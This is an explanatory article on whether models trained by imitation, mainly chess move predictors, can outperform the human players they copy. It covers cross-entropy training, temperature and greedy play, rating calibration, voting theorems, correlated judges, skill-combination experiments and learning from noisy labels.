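# Whether imitation of recorded human play can exceed the skill of its demonstrators

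## What does it mean for an imitator to outplay the players it copies?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns to act by copying the recorded choices of people or other programs, rather than by trial and reward. Its simplest form is called behavioural cloning, a name that Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, credits to the computer scientist Donald Michie. Much of the recent work uses chess, because online servers archive enormous numbers of human games and strong programs can grade any move.

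Imitators are not normally expected to outperform the people they copy, but exceptions have been reported since the method's early days. A model trained only to predict the moves of players rated about 1000 on the chess server Lichess is rewarded for naming the move such a player made, even when that move hangs a queen. These are weak players. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) put the mean Lichess rating at 1525, with 5% of people below 1000. The model seems bound to play like a 1000-rated player, and in a recent survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write that an imitator is "not in general intended to outperform the expert". But in the 1990s researchers cloned people who balanced poles, flew aircraft, drove cranes and ran electrical discharge machines, and Bratko reports that in every one of these domains the clone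 occasionally surpassed its original. The researchers called this the clean-up effect, though they could not guarantee that a given set of recordings would yield a working clone at all.

### From recorded moves to a move on the board

The position after 1.e4 e5 2.Bc4 Nc6 3.Qh5 illustrates the basic terms. White's queen and bishop both aim at the pawn on f7, which only the black king defends. Black can safely block the queen's path with 3...g6 or guard the pawn with 3...Qe7 or 3...Qf6. The natural-looking 3...Nf6 attacks the queen but allows 4.Qxf7 checkmate, as the playing site World Chess shows in its lesson on this trap. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1000-rated players choose 3...g6 in 45% of games, 3...Nf6 in 30%, 3...Qe7 in 15% and 3...Qf6 in 10%.

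An imitation model takes a position as input and assigns a probability to every possible move. This assignment is its policy. Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln *p* over the recorded games, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the move the player actually made. In this position, a model that exactly matches the players' move frequencies has an average loss of 1.24, the lowest possible. A model that puts 97% on 3...g6 and 1% on each of the others would play far better chess, but its average loss is 2.55. Training therefore penalizes strong play in positions where the demonstrators blunder.

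(A demonstrator is any player, engine or author whose recorded choices a model learns to predict. Papers usually write "expert", even for players rated under 1000.)

No single game contains the 45–30–15–10 split, because each game supplies only one move per position, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call a "hard label". The model learns the proportions only by fitting many games at once. It also can't simply count the moves played in each position. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that after about move 15 the demonstrators are very unlikely to have covered the position on the board, so the network must apply what it learned from similar ones.

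The usual test of an imitator is how often its most probable move matches the one the human played. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.1% for Maia-3, a model that receives the position and both players' ratings, on a test set of 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games. This figure measures fidelity to human play, and we cannot infer from it how well the model would do against an opponent.

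The model's policy gives each move a probability, and a setting called temperature affects how the program chooses among them. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and the model plays 3...Nf6, which allows mate, in 30% of games, as its demonstrators do. At τ = 0.5 the share of 3...g6 rises to 62% and that of 3...Nf6 falls slightly, to 28%. At τ = 0.1 the shares are 98% and just under 2%. Greedy play, the limit of low temperature, always takes the most probable move. This removes the blunder without retraining the network, but only because the most probable move here is sound. If 3...Nf6 had been the most common reply, greedy play would lose to the same trap every time.

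A policy measures how popular a move is, so judging how good it is requires a value, which estimates the chance of winning from a position or after a move. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) takes its values from Stockfish, a leading chess program. Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the paper converts a score of *c* into a win percentage with the formula 100/(1 + exp(−0.00368208*c*)). A lead of one pawn comes to about 59%, and a forced mate counts as 100%. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses values to define a blunder as a move that lowers the winning probability by more than 10 percentage points compared with the best move. By this definition 3...Nf6 is a blunder, since it takes Black's winning chances from roughly even to zero.

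Search means examining possible continuations before choosing a move. A program that searches tries 3...Nf6, checks White's replies, finds 4.Qxf7 and rejects the knight move, however popular it is among humans. An imitation model has no such step unless someone adds it. Maia-3 plays directly from its policy, as Litman (2026) notes in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*. The boundary is a little fuzzy, since Ruoss and colleagues describe their models as free of explicit search even though one of them scores each legal move and picks the highest. But such a model never follows a line of play several moves deep.

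### Ratings and rating pools

Whether a model outplays anyone is a matter of results, and chess condenses results into ratings. In the Elo system, which the international federation FIDE uses, a player who leads an opponent by *d* points has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

with a win counting one point and a draw half. A lead of 200 points gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. That could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. For official purposes FIDE works from a printed table, which the formula closely approximates according to FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*; the current regulations, FIDE (2023), list 0.76 for any lead from 198 to 206 points. After each game a rating moves in proportion to the gap between actual and expected score. For an established player below 2400 the multiplier is 20, so a 200-point favourite gains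 about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat.

The rating formula uses only the differences between players' ratings. Adding 300 points to everyone in a group leaves every prediction within the group unchanged, which is why FIDE can call its own scale "an arbitrary one". If two groups never play each other, their ratings can't be compared.

Lichess has several such groups, because it rates bullet, blitz, rapid and slower games separately. It uses Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, and starts newcomers at 1500. The public game archives label all of these ratings "Elo", as *UniMaia* (2026) explains, and many papers do the same. Lichess' *Chess rating systems* acknowledges that its ratings are often higher than FIDE's and explains that ratings compare players only within one group. A Lichess rating of 1000 has no FIDE equivalent, because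 FIDE publishes no rating below 1400.

Programs are even harder to place on a rating scale. *Giraffe* (2015) noted that computers and FIDE-rated humans had played too few games against each other to link their ratings. On Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues' largest network earned a blitz rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against bots. The researchers offer three possible reasons: people resign lost positions while bots play on, the two player pools hardly mix, and bots may punish tactical mistakes more harshly. Only the lack of mixing is purely a matter of calibration, so the 596-point gap can't be used to convert one rating to the other. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes bots that played only other bots, and there were so few weak ones that the weakest entrants kept facing the same opponents.

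Even a standard test opponent has no fixed rating. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) rates Stockfish's skill level 1 at about 1468, based on tournaments Stockfish played against itself, and warns that such figures shift with hardware, version and time control. Zhang and colleagues measured what they also call level 1 by playing it on Lichess against bots that imitate humans, and got 1552. A claim that a model beat its demonstrators by 100 points therefore means little without knowing how the researchers put both on the same scale.

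### Better than which players?

Zhang and colleagues gave the effect its research name, transcendence, and a definition. Let *f*₁ to *f*ₖ be the demonstrators, each treated as a policy. A reward *r*(*x*, *y*) grades move *y* in position *x*, and *R*(*f*) is the average reward that policy *f* earns over a set of test positions. A trained model *f̂* transcends its demonstrators when

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

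so the comparison is with the best of them.

Two hypothetical players, Anna and Boris, each supply half of the record for the position after 3.Qh5. Anna plays 3...Nf6 in 20% of her games and Boris in 40% of his, which gives the 30% used above. If a sound reply earns a reward of 1 and the blunder earns 0, Anna earns 0.80, Boris 0.60, and their average is 0.70. A perfect copy at temperature 1 also earns 0.70, which matches the average but is lower than Anna's score. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setting plain copying can never beat the best demonstrator. With greedy play the model earns 1.00 and passes Anna. Any competent club player would also earn 1.00 here, and the model matches a world champion only in that both avoid a beginner's mistake.

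Reports that a model "beats the humans it learned from" can mean any of three things. It may beat the average demonstrator, which is easy if some of the demonstrators are very weak. It may beat the best one, which is transcendence. Or it may beat all humans, including those who contributed nothing to the record. These can require very different levels of skill. A model that learned from players rated up to 1000 and then played at 1500 would have transcended by a wide margin, but it would be near the median Lichess player. Engines that search are "decisively superhuman", as Monroe and colleagues put it, but they did not reach that level by copying people.

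Experiments also have to replace the maximum in the definition with something measurable. To train their ChessFormer models, Zhang and colleagues used only games by players under a chosen rating and took that cap as the level to beat. Some of the models did end up rated above their sources. The cap is a reasonable proxy, but ratings are estimates, and among a great many players rated below 1000, some will have been stronger than that when they played. A model rated slightly above the cap may therefore not have surpassed its best demonstrator. An excess of several hundred points is much harder to explain by rating error.

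The term has since spread beyond chess. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) applies it to any imitative model that outperforms the sources of its data.

### What the record contains

Whether an imitator can outplay its demonstrators also depends on what the record of their play contains. Four kinds of record recur in the literature.

| Kind of record | What it might hold for the position after 3.Qh5 | Demonstrators |
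|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 3...Nf6 in one game, 3...g6 in another | The players |
| Moves with results | The same moves, and who won each game | The players |
| Positions labelled by an engine | A win percentage for every legal reply, or the engine's preferred reply | The engine |
| Written text | Game scores, annotations, a lesson on this very mate | The authors |

Real datasets do not always fit into one category. The game transcripts that Zhang and colleagues used include the result as well as the moves, but the result comes after the last move, so a model that processes the transcript from left to right predicts that game's moves without it. Monroe and colleagues train Maia-3 to predict the next move and, through a separate output, the outcome of the game. Neither model uses results to favor winning moves over losing ones. Methods that do this from a fixed record, without playing new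 games, are called offline reinforcement learning and are not pure imitation.

Engine-labelled records cause the most confusion, because they often start from human games. Ruoss and colleagues extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion values. The humans contributed only the positions. The researchers correctly call training a model on Stockfish's preferred moves behavioural cloning, but the demonstrator is then Stockfish (usually called the "oracle"). Such a model could beat every human in the database and still be weaker than Stockfish.

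The comparison is harder to set up with written text, because authors have no common rating and a text about chess mixes its author's own judgement with other people's moves and with corrections made after the game. In the lesson from World Chess, the losing move is written "Nf6??", where the two question marks are the standard sign for a blunder. A model trained on this text is therefore given the move along with a warning that the player did not have when choosing it.

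## How can copying many flawed players average out their mistakes?

Zhang and colleagues explain transcendence, in which a model outplays its demonstrators, as the result of a vote. When many players make different mistakes in the same position, the good move gets more votes than any single mistake. A model that always plays the most popular move therefore avoids mistakes that each demonstrator sometimes makes. The theory consists of four propositions with short proofs, and it depends heavily on the players making different mistakes.

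The argument starts from an idealized record of play. Each of *k* players has a policy *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*), the probability that player *i* chooses move *y* in position *x*. Each entry in the record comes from drawing a position at random, picking one of the *k* players with equal probability, and writing down the move that player makes. Every position has a nonzero chance of being drawn. The learner gets unlimited data and can represent any policy. These conditions are far more favorable than those of any real experiment, so if the learner falls short under them, the cause can't be a small dataset or a small network.

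### Why a perfect copy cannot beat the best player

With unlimited data, the policy with the lowest cross-entropy loss is the one that matches the move frequencies in the record. All the players contribute equally, so those frequencies are the average of their policies:

$$\hat f(y|x)=\bar f(y|x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

The expected reward in a position is the sum, over all moves, of each move's reward times its probability. That makes it linear in the policy: averaging several policies averages their rewards. The same holds after averaging over the test positions, and therefore

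$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i)\le \max_i R(f_i)$$

because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. This is Proposition 1, and its whole proof. The copy of Anna and Boris at temperature 1 scored 0.70 because that is halfway between 0.80 and 0.60.

The argument holds even if the players contributed unequal shares of the record, as long as each player's share is the same in every position. If Anna supplied 90% of the record in every position, the copy would score 0.78, still below her 0.80.

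The average of many people's guesses is often very good, but chess moves can't be averaged the way numbers can. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) built an earlier formal model of imitation and listed noise first among five ways an imitator could outperform the people it copies, because the average of several answers has a smaller error than those answers have on average. The answers in that model are numbers. If one person puts the length of a bridge at 90 metres and another at 110, and it is 100 metres long, both are off by 10 and their average is exact. In chess, a program halfway between 3...g6 and 3...Nf6 plays each of them in half its games, so it allows checkmate in half its games. To benefit from the players' disagreement, it has to pick one of the moves.

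### Low temperature as a vote

Greedy play picks a single move. Imagine that each player splits one vote among the possible moves according to that player's own probabilities. The averaged policy gives each move's share of the vote, and greedy play chooses the move with the largest share. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, although the winning move often gets less than half the vote. When a move's share in a two-way contest rises from 49% to 51%, greedy play switches from never choosing it to always choosing it. This choice isn't linear in the shares, so the proof of Proposition 1 no longer applies.

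By Proposition 2, greedy play beats the best demonstrator if and only if the model beats that demonstrator at every temperature from zero up to some value below 1. As the temperature τ falls towards zero, the policy approaches greedy play (with any tied moves equally likely), and its average reward approaches that of greedy play. So if greedy play is strictly better than the best demonstrator, a policy close enough to it is better too. The converse is immediate because the range includes temperature zero, which is greedy play.

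To define temperature, Zhang and colleagues divide each probability by τ and exponentiate the result, instead of raising the probability to the power 1/τ. Their formula therefore doesn't return the learned policy at τ = 1. A move with a 40% share against six rivals at 10% each would come out at only 18%. Both formulas lead to the same greedy limit, and the proof uses only that limit.

Proposition 2 doesn't show that greedy play beats anyone. To prove that it does, Zhang and colleagues need assumptions about the demonstrators' mistakes, and they give two sets in Propositions 3 and 4.

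### Mistakes that scatter

Proposition 3 needs only one demonstrator. With probability ρ this player chooses a move completely at random, and otherwise plays the best move. Where a position has a single best move among |*Y*| possible ones, the player's policy is

$$f_\rho(y|x)=\frac{\rho}{|Y|}+(1-\rho)\,\mathbf 1[y\text{ is best}]$$

The player's random choices add the same probability to every move, so the best move is always the most probable. Greedy play, which always picks the most probable move, is therefore perfect. It scores higher than the player, whose random choices are sometimes bad, and by Proposition 2 so does sampling at any low enough temperature.

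Take a position with seven possible moves, and set ρ = 0.7. The player finds the best move 40% of the time and plays each of the other six 10% of the time. A copy at temperature 1 is right 40% of the time, like the player. A greedy copy is always right. The same would be true of a player who moves at random 99% of the time, whose best move has a 15.1% share against 14.1% for each of the others. That a near-random player could teach perfect chess shows how much work the assumption of evenly scattered mistakes is doing. (With so thin a margin, it would also take an enormous number of games to tell which move is ahead.)

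Proposition 4 concerns specialists. It divides the positions into *k* groups and assigns each player one group in which to play perfectly, while the player moves at random in all the others. Suppose there are ten players, ten equally common groups and again seven moves. Each player finds the best move in about 23% of positions, which is all of one tenth plus a seventh of the rest. In each position, one player chooses the best move and the other nine choose at random, so the best move gets about 23% of the votes and each of the others gets about 13%. Greedy play therefore finds the best move in every position. The proposition requires only that the test include positions from at least two groups, since a player tested solely on their own specialty would already be perfect.

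Its weak point is the assumption that players move at random outside their specialty. If the nine non-specialists choose one tempting wrong move 25% of the time instead of 14%, and spread the rest evenly, the tempting move gets 22.5% of the vote and the best move 21.3%. Greedy play then picks the tempting move, even though one player in ten knows the best one for certain. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* describes this as the normal case because non-experts often share misconceptions.

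### Mistakes that coincide

Zhang and colleagues also sketch a case in which two players each prefer a different bad move. In an example with invented numbers, Anna and Boris each find the best move 45% of the time, and the other 55% of the time Anna falls into one trap and Boris into another. A greedy copy of either player alone would always fall into that player's trap. In their joint record, the best move makes up 45% of the moves and each trap 27.5%, so a greedy copy of both players always plays the best move.

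If all the players instead fall for the same trap 55% of the time and find the best move 45% of the time, no player is worse than before, but the trap is now the most common move, so greedy play is wrong every time. The table shows how often a copy finds the best move in each case, using the ordinary definition of temperature.

| Temperature | Best move 40%, six mistakes at 10% each | Best move 45%, two traps at 27.5% each | Best move 45%, one shared trap at 55% |
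|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 57% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 78% | 31% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99% | 12% |
| Greedy play | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the imitating model choose the players' most common move more often. Whether that helps overall depends on how often that move is sound, and on how much is at stake in the positions where it isn't.

### From one move to a whole game

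Real players find an acceptable move most of the time, so the gain per move is much smaller than in these examples, but it accumulates over a game. If blunders are independent, a player who blunders on 3% of moves has a 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%, chance of playing 40 moves without one. Reducing the blunder rate to 1% more than doubles that chance, to 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%.

A mixture of scattered and shared mistakes can produce this improvement. Suppose one position in a hundred contains a trap that catches 55% of the players. The trap accounts for 0.55 percentage points of their 3% blunder rate, and scattered slips account for the other 2.45. Greedy play eliminates the slips but falls into the trap every time, so its blunder rate is 1%. It does worse than its demonstrators in the trap positions but still plays twice as many clean games. Zhang and colleagues' chess measurements are consistent with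 this explanation, since lowering the temperature helped a great deal in a few positions and little in most.

The calculation leaves out some of what makes chess difficult. Blunders are probably not independent, since a player under pressure is likely to make several, and a game without blunders isn't necessarily a win. The theory also grades single moves over a fixed set of test positions, but in a game, a program's moves determine which positions it faces next. A program that blunders less often than its demonstrators will also reach positions that they seldom reached.

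### Juries and ensembles

The idea that a vote can be more accurate than the individual voters goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 analysed juries choosing between two options, one of them correct. If each juror is right with the same probability *p*, greater than one half, and the jurors err independently, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote, with the probability approaching 1 as the jury grows. With *p* = 0.6, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 jurors and about 98% with 101. If *p* is below one half, adding jurors makes the right verdict less likely.

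A chess position usually offers more than two moves, and in the seven-move example each player is right only 40% of the time. This fails Condorcet's condition, but that condition is stricter than necessary. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extended the analysis to plurality voting among several options, where each voter need only be more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one. The example meets this requirement, since players choose the best move 40% of the time and each wrong move only 10% of the time. With fifty independent votes, the best move comes first more than 99% of the time.

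The same principle underlies ensembles in machine learning, which are groups of models that vote on an answer or average their outputs. Zhang and colleagues relate their result to this work, including studies in which diverse teams of Go programs outplayed uniform teams whose members were individually stronger. An ensemble runs several models for each answer, whereas an imitator trained on many players is a single network. It combines the players' conflicting moves during training, when it fits its probabilities to them, so lowering the temperature takes no extra computation during play.

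The assumption that jurors err independently is doubtful. *Jury Theorems* argues that it conflicts with the assumption of competence, which is that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. Chess shows why. Across many positions, players' errors are not independent, because hard positions lead many players to err together. Considering only one position can restore independence, but some positions are traps in which the typical player is more likely to be wrong than right, so the competence assumption fails. *Jury Theorems* concludes that the infallibility of huge groups is an artifact of unjustified premises, but that the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable still holds.

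### How many independent votes?

Statisticians have a standard way to discount votes that tend to be wrong together. Let *n* judges each be right with probability *s*, and let *r* be the correlation between any two judges' errors. If the judges were independent, the number of correct votes would have variance *ns*(1 − *s*). Correlation adds a term *rs*(1 − *s*) for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The share of correct votes is then only as steady as it would be with

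$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent judges. The statistician Leslie Kish developed this correction for surveys, where members of one household tend to give similar answers. At *r* = 0.2, a thousand judges count as 1000/200.8, or about five. A million would hardly do better, because as *n* grows the formula approaches 1/*r*.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven developers as a panel for grading text. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The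 panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel of equally accurate but independent judges. On two further datasets the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, so the vote did not transcend in Zhang and colleagues' sense. More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped.

Models from different developers may resemble one another more than people do. Kohli estimated that panels of ten human annotators would count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the same datasets. But Kohli drew labels at random from the pool of human answers to each item, so the estimate includes only the correlation caused by some items being harder or more ambiguous than others. Chess players who learned from the same books or repeat the same opening habits could be more alike than a pooled record shows.

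A vote can still help when the effective number is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a panel of 21 judge configurations for labelling products in online shops that outperformed each of its members. Their average correlation was 0.36, which gives an effective number of about 2.6, only slightly better than Kohli's. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that a panel's effective number depends on how it is measured. Across three datasets, their 32 judges counted as about two when each answer was scored as right or wrong, as 2.3 to 3.8 when measured by how closely the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, and as 4.2 to 6.5 when measured by the variety of the judges' errors.

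The formula has a more basic limitation here, which *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes for language models that answer the same question many times. It gives the exact average share of correct answers, but not which answer wins a vote. A vote converges on the most common answer, so with enough votes its accuracy is the proportion of questions on which the most common answer is right. On every other question, more votes make a wrong answer more likely to win.

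Two invented sets of positions show that players' average accuracy and the correlation between their errors don't determine how often their most popular move is right. Each position offers a sound move and a blunder. In set A, 95% of players find the sound move in half the positions and 55% find it in the other half. In set B, 85% find it in four positions out of five and 35% in the fifth. In both sets the average player is right 75% of the time and the correlation between players' errors is 0.21, so any number of players is equivalent to fewer than five independent judges. Greedy play, which always chooses the most popular move, is right in every position of set A but only 80% of set B. A greedy imitator with unlimited data would get the same results, because its accuracy depends on how many positions have a blunder as the most popular move.

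The unfavourable case has occurred with language models, in a technique called self-consistency that takes many answers from one model and returns the most common. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that this voting made small models less accurate on most problems in a hard science benchmark, because their answers concentrated on a wrong one. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that voting helped on easy questions and was neutral or harmful on hard ones. A model answering repeatedly resembles the single erratic player of Proposition 3, except that its mistakes are not evenly spread. If chess behaves similarly, greedy play should help most where the demonstrators usually choose well, and hurt where the problems are beyond them.

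### Relaxing the assumptions

A model can outperform its best demonstrator without the unlimited data that the theory assumes. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple linear model on 10,000 examples, each a point in 100 dimensions that belonged to one of ten classes. One of five simulated experts, chosen at random, labelled each example using its own distorted version of the true rule. Each expert erred wherever its rule differed from the true one, unlike the player in Proposition 3, who errs at random. The model still beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

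Averaging out consistent errors takes more than one demonstrator. One erratic player is enough in Proposition 3 because the player makes a fresh mistake each time, so a thousand games provide a thousand separate votes. A player who always falls for the same trap casts the same wrong vote in every game, and only other players can outvote it. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* tested consistent errors using facts about fictional people and places. Each simulated expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the rest. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ten million short texts by these experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy play. At temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to the experts', as Proposition 1 predicts. Because the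 false beliefs were chosen independently, the result shows how well voting can work in favourable conditions, but not how often those conditions occur.

Two other assumptions matter more, because if either fails, the outcome no longer depends on voting alone. If players supply more of the record in the positions they handle best, their shares vary with the position and Proposition 1 no longer holds, so a copy may beat them all even at temperature 1. If a test position is unlike anything in the record, no player has voted on it, and the copy's move depends on how the network generalizes.

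In the theory, the winner of a vote is always a move that some demonstrator plays. Cunningham distinguishes between beating the best human overall and beating, on each question, whichever human did best on it. Reducing noise and pooling expertise can achieve the first, but a vote can't achieve the second because it can at most match the best answer somebody gave. Zhang and colleagues similarly limit their own result, writing that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise.

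## Can a copy combine or extend what its sources know separately?

Besides voting, a model can outperform the people it copies by relying on different sources for different questions, or by combining facts that no single source held together. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* calls these skill selection and skill generalization. A model that starts with some knowledge of the subject has a further advantage, because it may not learn some of its teacher's mistakes.

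### Experts who keep to their subject

The proof that a plain copy can't beat its best demonstrator assumes that each demonstrator's share of the record is the same in every position. Zhang and colleagues left other cases for later work. This assumption is often false for real records. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, and chess players mostly reach positions from the openings they prefer.

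Skill selection drops the assumption. Let *g*(*i*|*x*) be the share of the record on input *x* that comes from expert *i*. With unlimited data, a copy at temperature 1 reproduces the weighted average

$$\bar f(y|x)=\sum_i g(i|x)\,f_i(y|x)$$

The weights now vary with the input, so the copy's output on each subject is weighted towards whichever source supplies most of the record on it. The frequencies in the record already reflect each source's share, so the copy doesn't require information about who wrote what.

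Suppose Anna plays soundly in 90% of endgame positions and 50% of opening positions, and Boris does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 70%. If each supplies half the recorded moves in both phases, the copy also scores 70%. If each supplies 80% of the moves in their stronger phase, the copy scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, beating both players at temperature 1 without any vote. But if each supplies 80% of the moves in their weaker phase, the copy scores 58%, worse than either player.

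Theorem 2.1 of *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* states the general condition for two experts, *a* and *b*. Let *r*ₓ(*f*) be the average reward of policy *f* on input *x*. The copy can transcend only if

$$\mathbb E_{x}\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big]>0$$

where the average runs over the test inputs. The first bracket measures how much better expert *a* does on an input, and the second how much more of the record there comes from *a*. Their product must be positive on average, so the expert who is better on a question must tend to be the one who writes about it. In the example it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for endgames and the same for openings.

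The copy's reward on each input is the weighted average of the experts' rewards, so it beats *a* only if *g*(*b*|*x*)(*r*ₓ(*f_b*) − *r*ₓ(*f_a*)) is positive on average, and beats *b* only if the same holds with *a* and *b* swapped. Adding the two inequalities proves the theorem.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. When Anna scored 0.80 and Boris 0.60 on the queen trap, and Anna supplied 90% of the record, the expression came to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, yet the copy scored 0.78, below Anna's 0.80. On any one input, a weighted average also can't exceed the best expert's reward, so the copy of the endgame player and the opening player can't score above 0.90, however they divide the work.

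Specialization can also let the correct move win a vote despite shared mistakes, if specialists supply more of the games in the positions they know best. In the earlier example of ten players and seven moves, a tempting wrong move beat the specialist's correct move by 22.5% to 21.3%. If the specialist supplies twice as many games in those positions as each of the others, the correct move wins by 28.4% to 20.5%.

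### The knowledge-graph experiments

The researchers tested these routes with the same fictional world as in their voting experiment, a network of about 54,500 facts linking some 25,000 entities. They took its structure from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model invent the names so that the facts could not already be in any model's training data. The simulated experts wrote sentences like "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss".

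For skill selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert a different accuracy on each cluster. Each expert knew 1% of all the facts in one version of the experiment and 10% in another. An expert with accuracy *s* on a cluster wrote down each fact in it with probability α*s* + (1 − α). At α = 1, experts wrote nothing about clusters they knew nothing about, and at α = 0 they wrote about every cluster equally. The researchers varied α between 0.8 and 1 and trained GPT-2 on a million paragraphs. The model's accuracy rose with α, and with enough experts it came close to 100% even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

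When experts know so little, even small departures from α = 1 sharply reduce the share of statements that are true. If an expert knows 1% of the facts perfectly and is wrong about the rest, everything the expert writes at α = 1 is true. At α = 0.8, the expert also writes down a fifth of the falsehoods, and only about 5% of the statements are true. The experiment was still an easy test of skill selection, which is supposed to help when non-experts share a misconception, because the experts again held randomly chosen false beliefs and shared few of them.

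Many real demonstrators also do things they are not good at. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats each demonstrator's record as a mixture of good and bad behaviour in unknown proportions. The method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action, and uses the differences between demonstrators to separate the two kinds of behaviour. These differences don't show which kind is good, so an expert must also judge at least one action. The agent then practises in the environment, with the estimated quality of its actions as a reward. The method worked on simulated control tasks even when only 5–15% of each demonstrator's actions were good, but the practice takes it well beyond imitation.

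### Joining facts that no expert holds together

In skill generalization, no single expert can answer the question. For example, one expert's paragraphs might name the screenwriter of a fictional film, and another's might name the award that screenwriter received. A two-hop query asks which award the film's screenwriter received, so answering it requires both facts.

The researchers gave each expert one cluster of facts and no false beliefs, and switched to a larger model, a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. It trained on six million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 two-hop sentences that each combined two facts from one expert's cluster. The test queries joined facts from different clusters. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of these queries correctly, compared with 20% for always giving the most common answer of the right type.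 Rewording the paragraphs in several ways raised accuracy to 37%, but rewording the two-hop sentences had no effect.

Accuracy exceeded 60% when the model first wrote out the intermediate step, such as the screenwriter's name. Writing out that step turns the problem back into skill selection, since some expert knows the answer to each step. Most of the gain therefore came from splitting the question into parts that the record already covers.

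*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* also explains why a model might learn to combine facts. Memorizing two-hop answers requires storing one entry per training example, while composing them requires storing only the single facts plus a fixed overhead for the composing step. If learning favours the simpler solution, the model should start composing once the two-hop examples outnumber the single facts by more than that overhead. The experiment had 80,000 two-hop examples and about 54,500 single facts, so the argument implies near-perfect answers unless the overhead was very large. The 34% result suggests that the network's bias toward simple solutions is much weaker than the argument assumes.

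The researchers acknowledge that their setting is artificial and that their framework leaves out what they call skill discovery. Even the hardest queries have answers that follow from recorded facts by a rule the model was shown 80,000 times, but there is no such rule for finding a new strategic idea in chess.

### Learning from labels that are mostly wrong

Image classification offers older and stronger evidence that a model can be more accurate than its training data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits using 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct. The best network still classified 91% of the test images correctly. With ten random labels for each correct one, another network reached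 85% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

The digit experiment closely resembles the erratic player of Proposition 3, who moves at random 99% of the time. The correct digit received 10.9% of the labels and each wrong digit 9.9%, and that one-percentage-point margin was enough. The researchers also biased the errors towards particular wrong digits. Accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one, as the voting theory predicts.

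These networks needed about 2,000 correct labels, or 22,000 examples in all, to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten random labels for each correct one. With fifty random labels for each correct one, they needed 10,000 correct labels and more than half a million examples in all.

In most of these experiments the same image appeared many times with different labels, which makes it easy to take a majority vote among the labels. But when the researchers put the random labels on images that appeared nowhere else in the training set, the results were essentially the same. The network must have pooled labels across similar images, as a chess imitator has to do across similar positions.

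Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a matching limit for evenly spread errors. With *K* classes and unlimited data, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy if the share of wrong labels stays below (*K* − 1)/*K*. For ten digits, the limit is 90%, and the digit experiment came within a percentage point of it.

### Students that know more than their teacher

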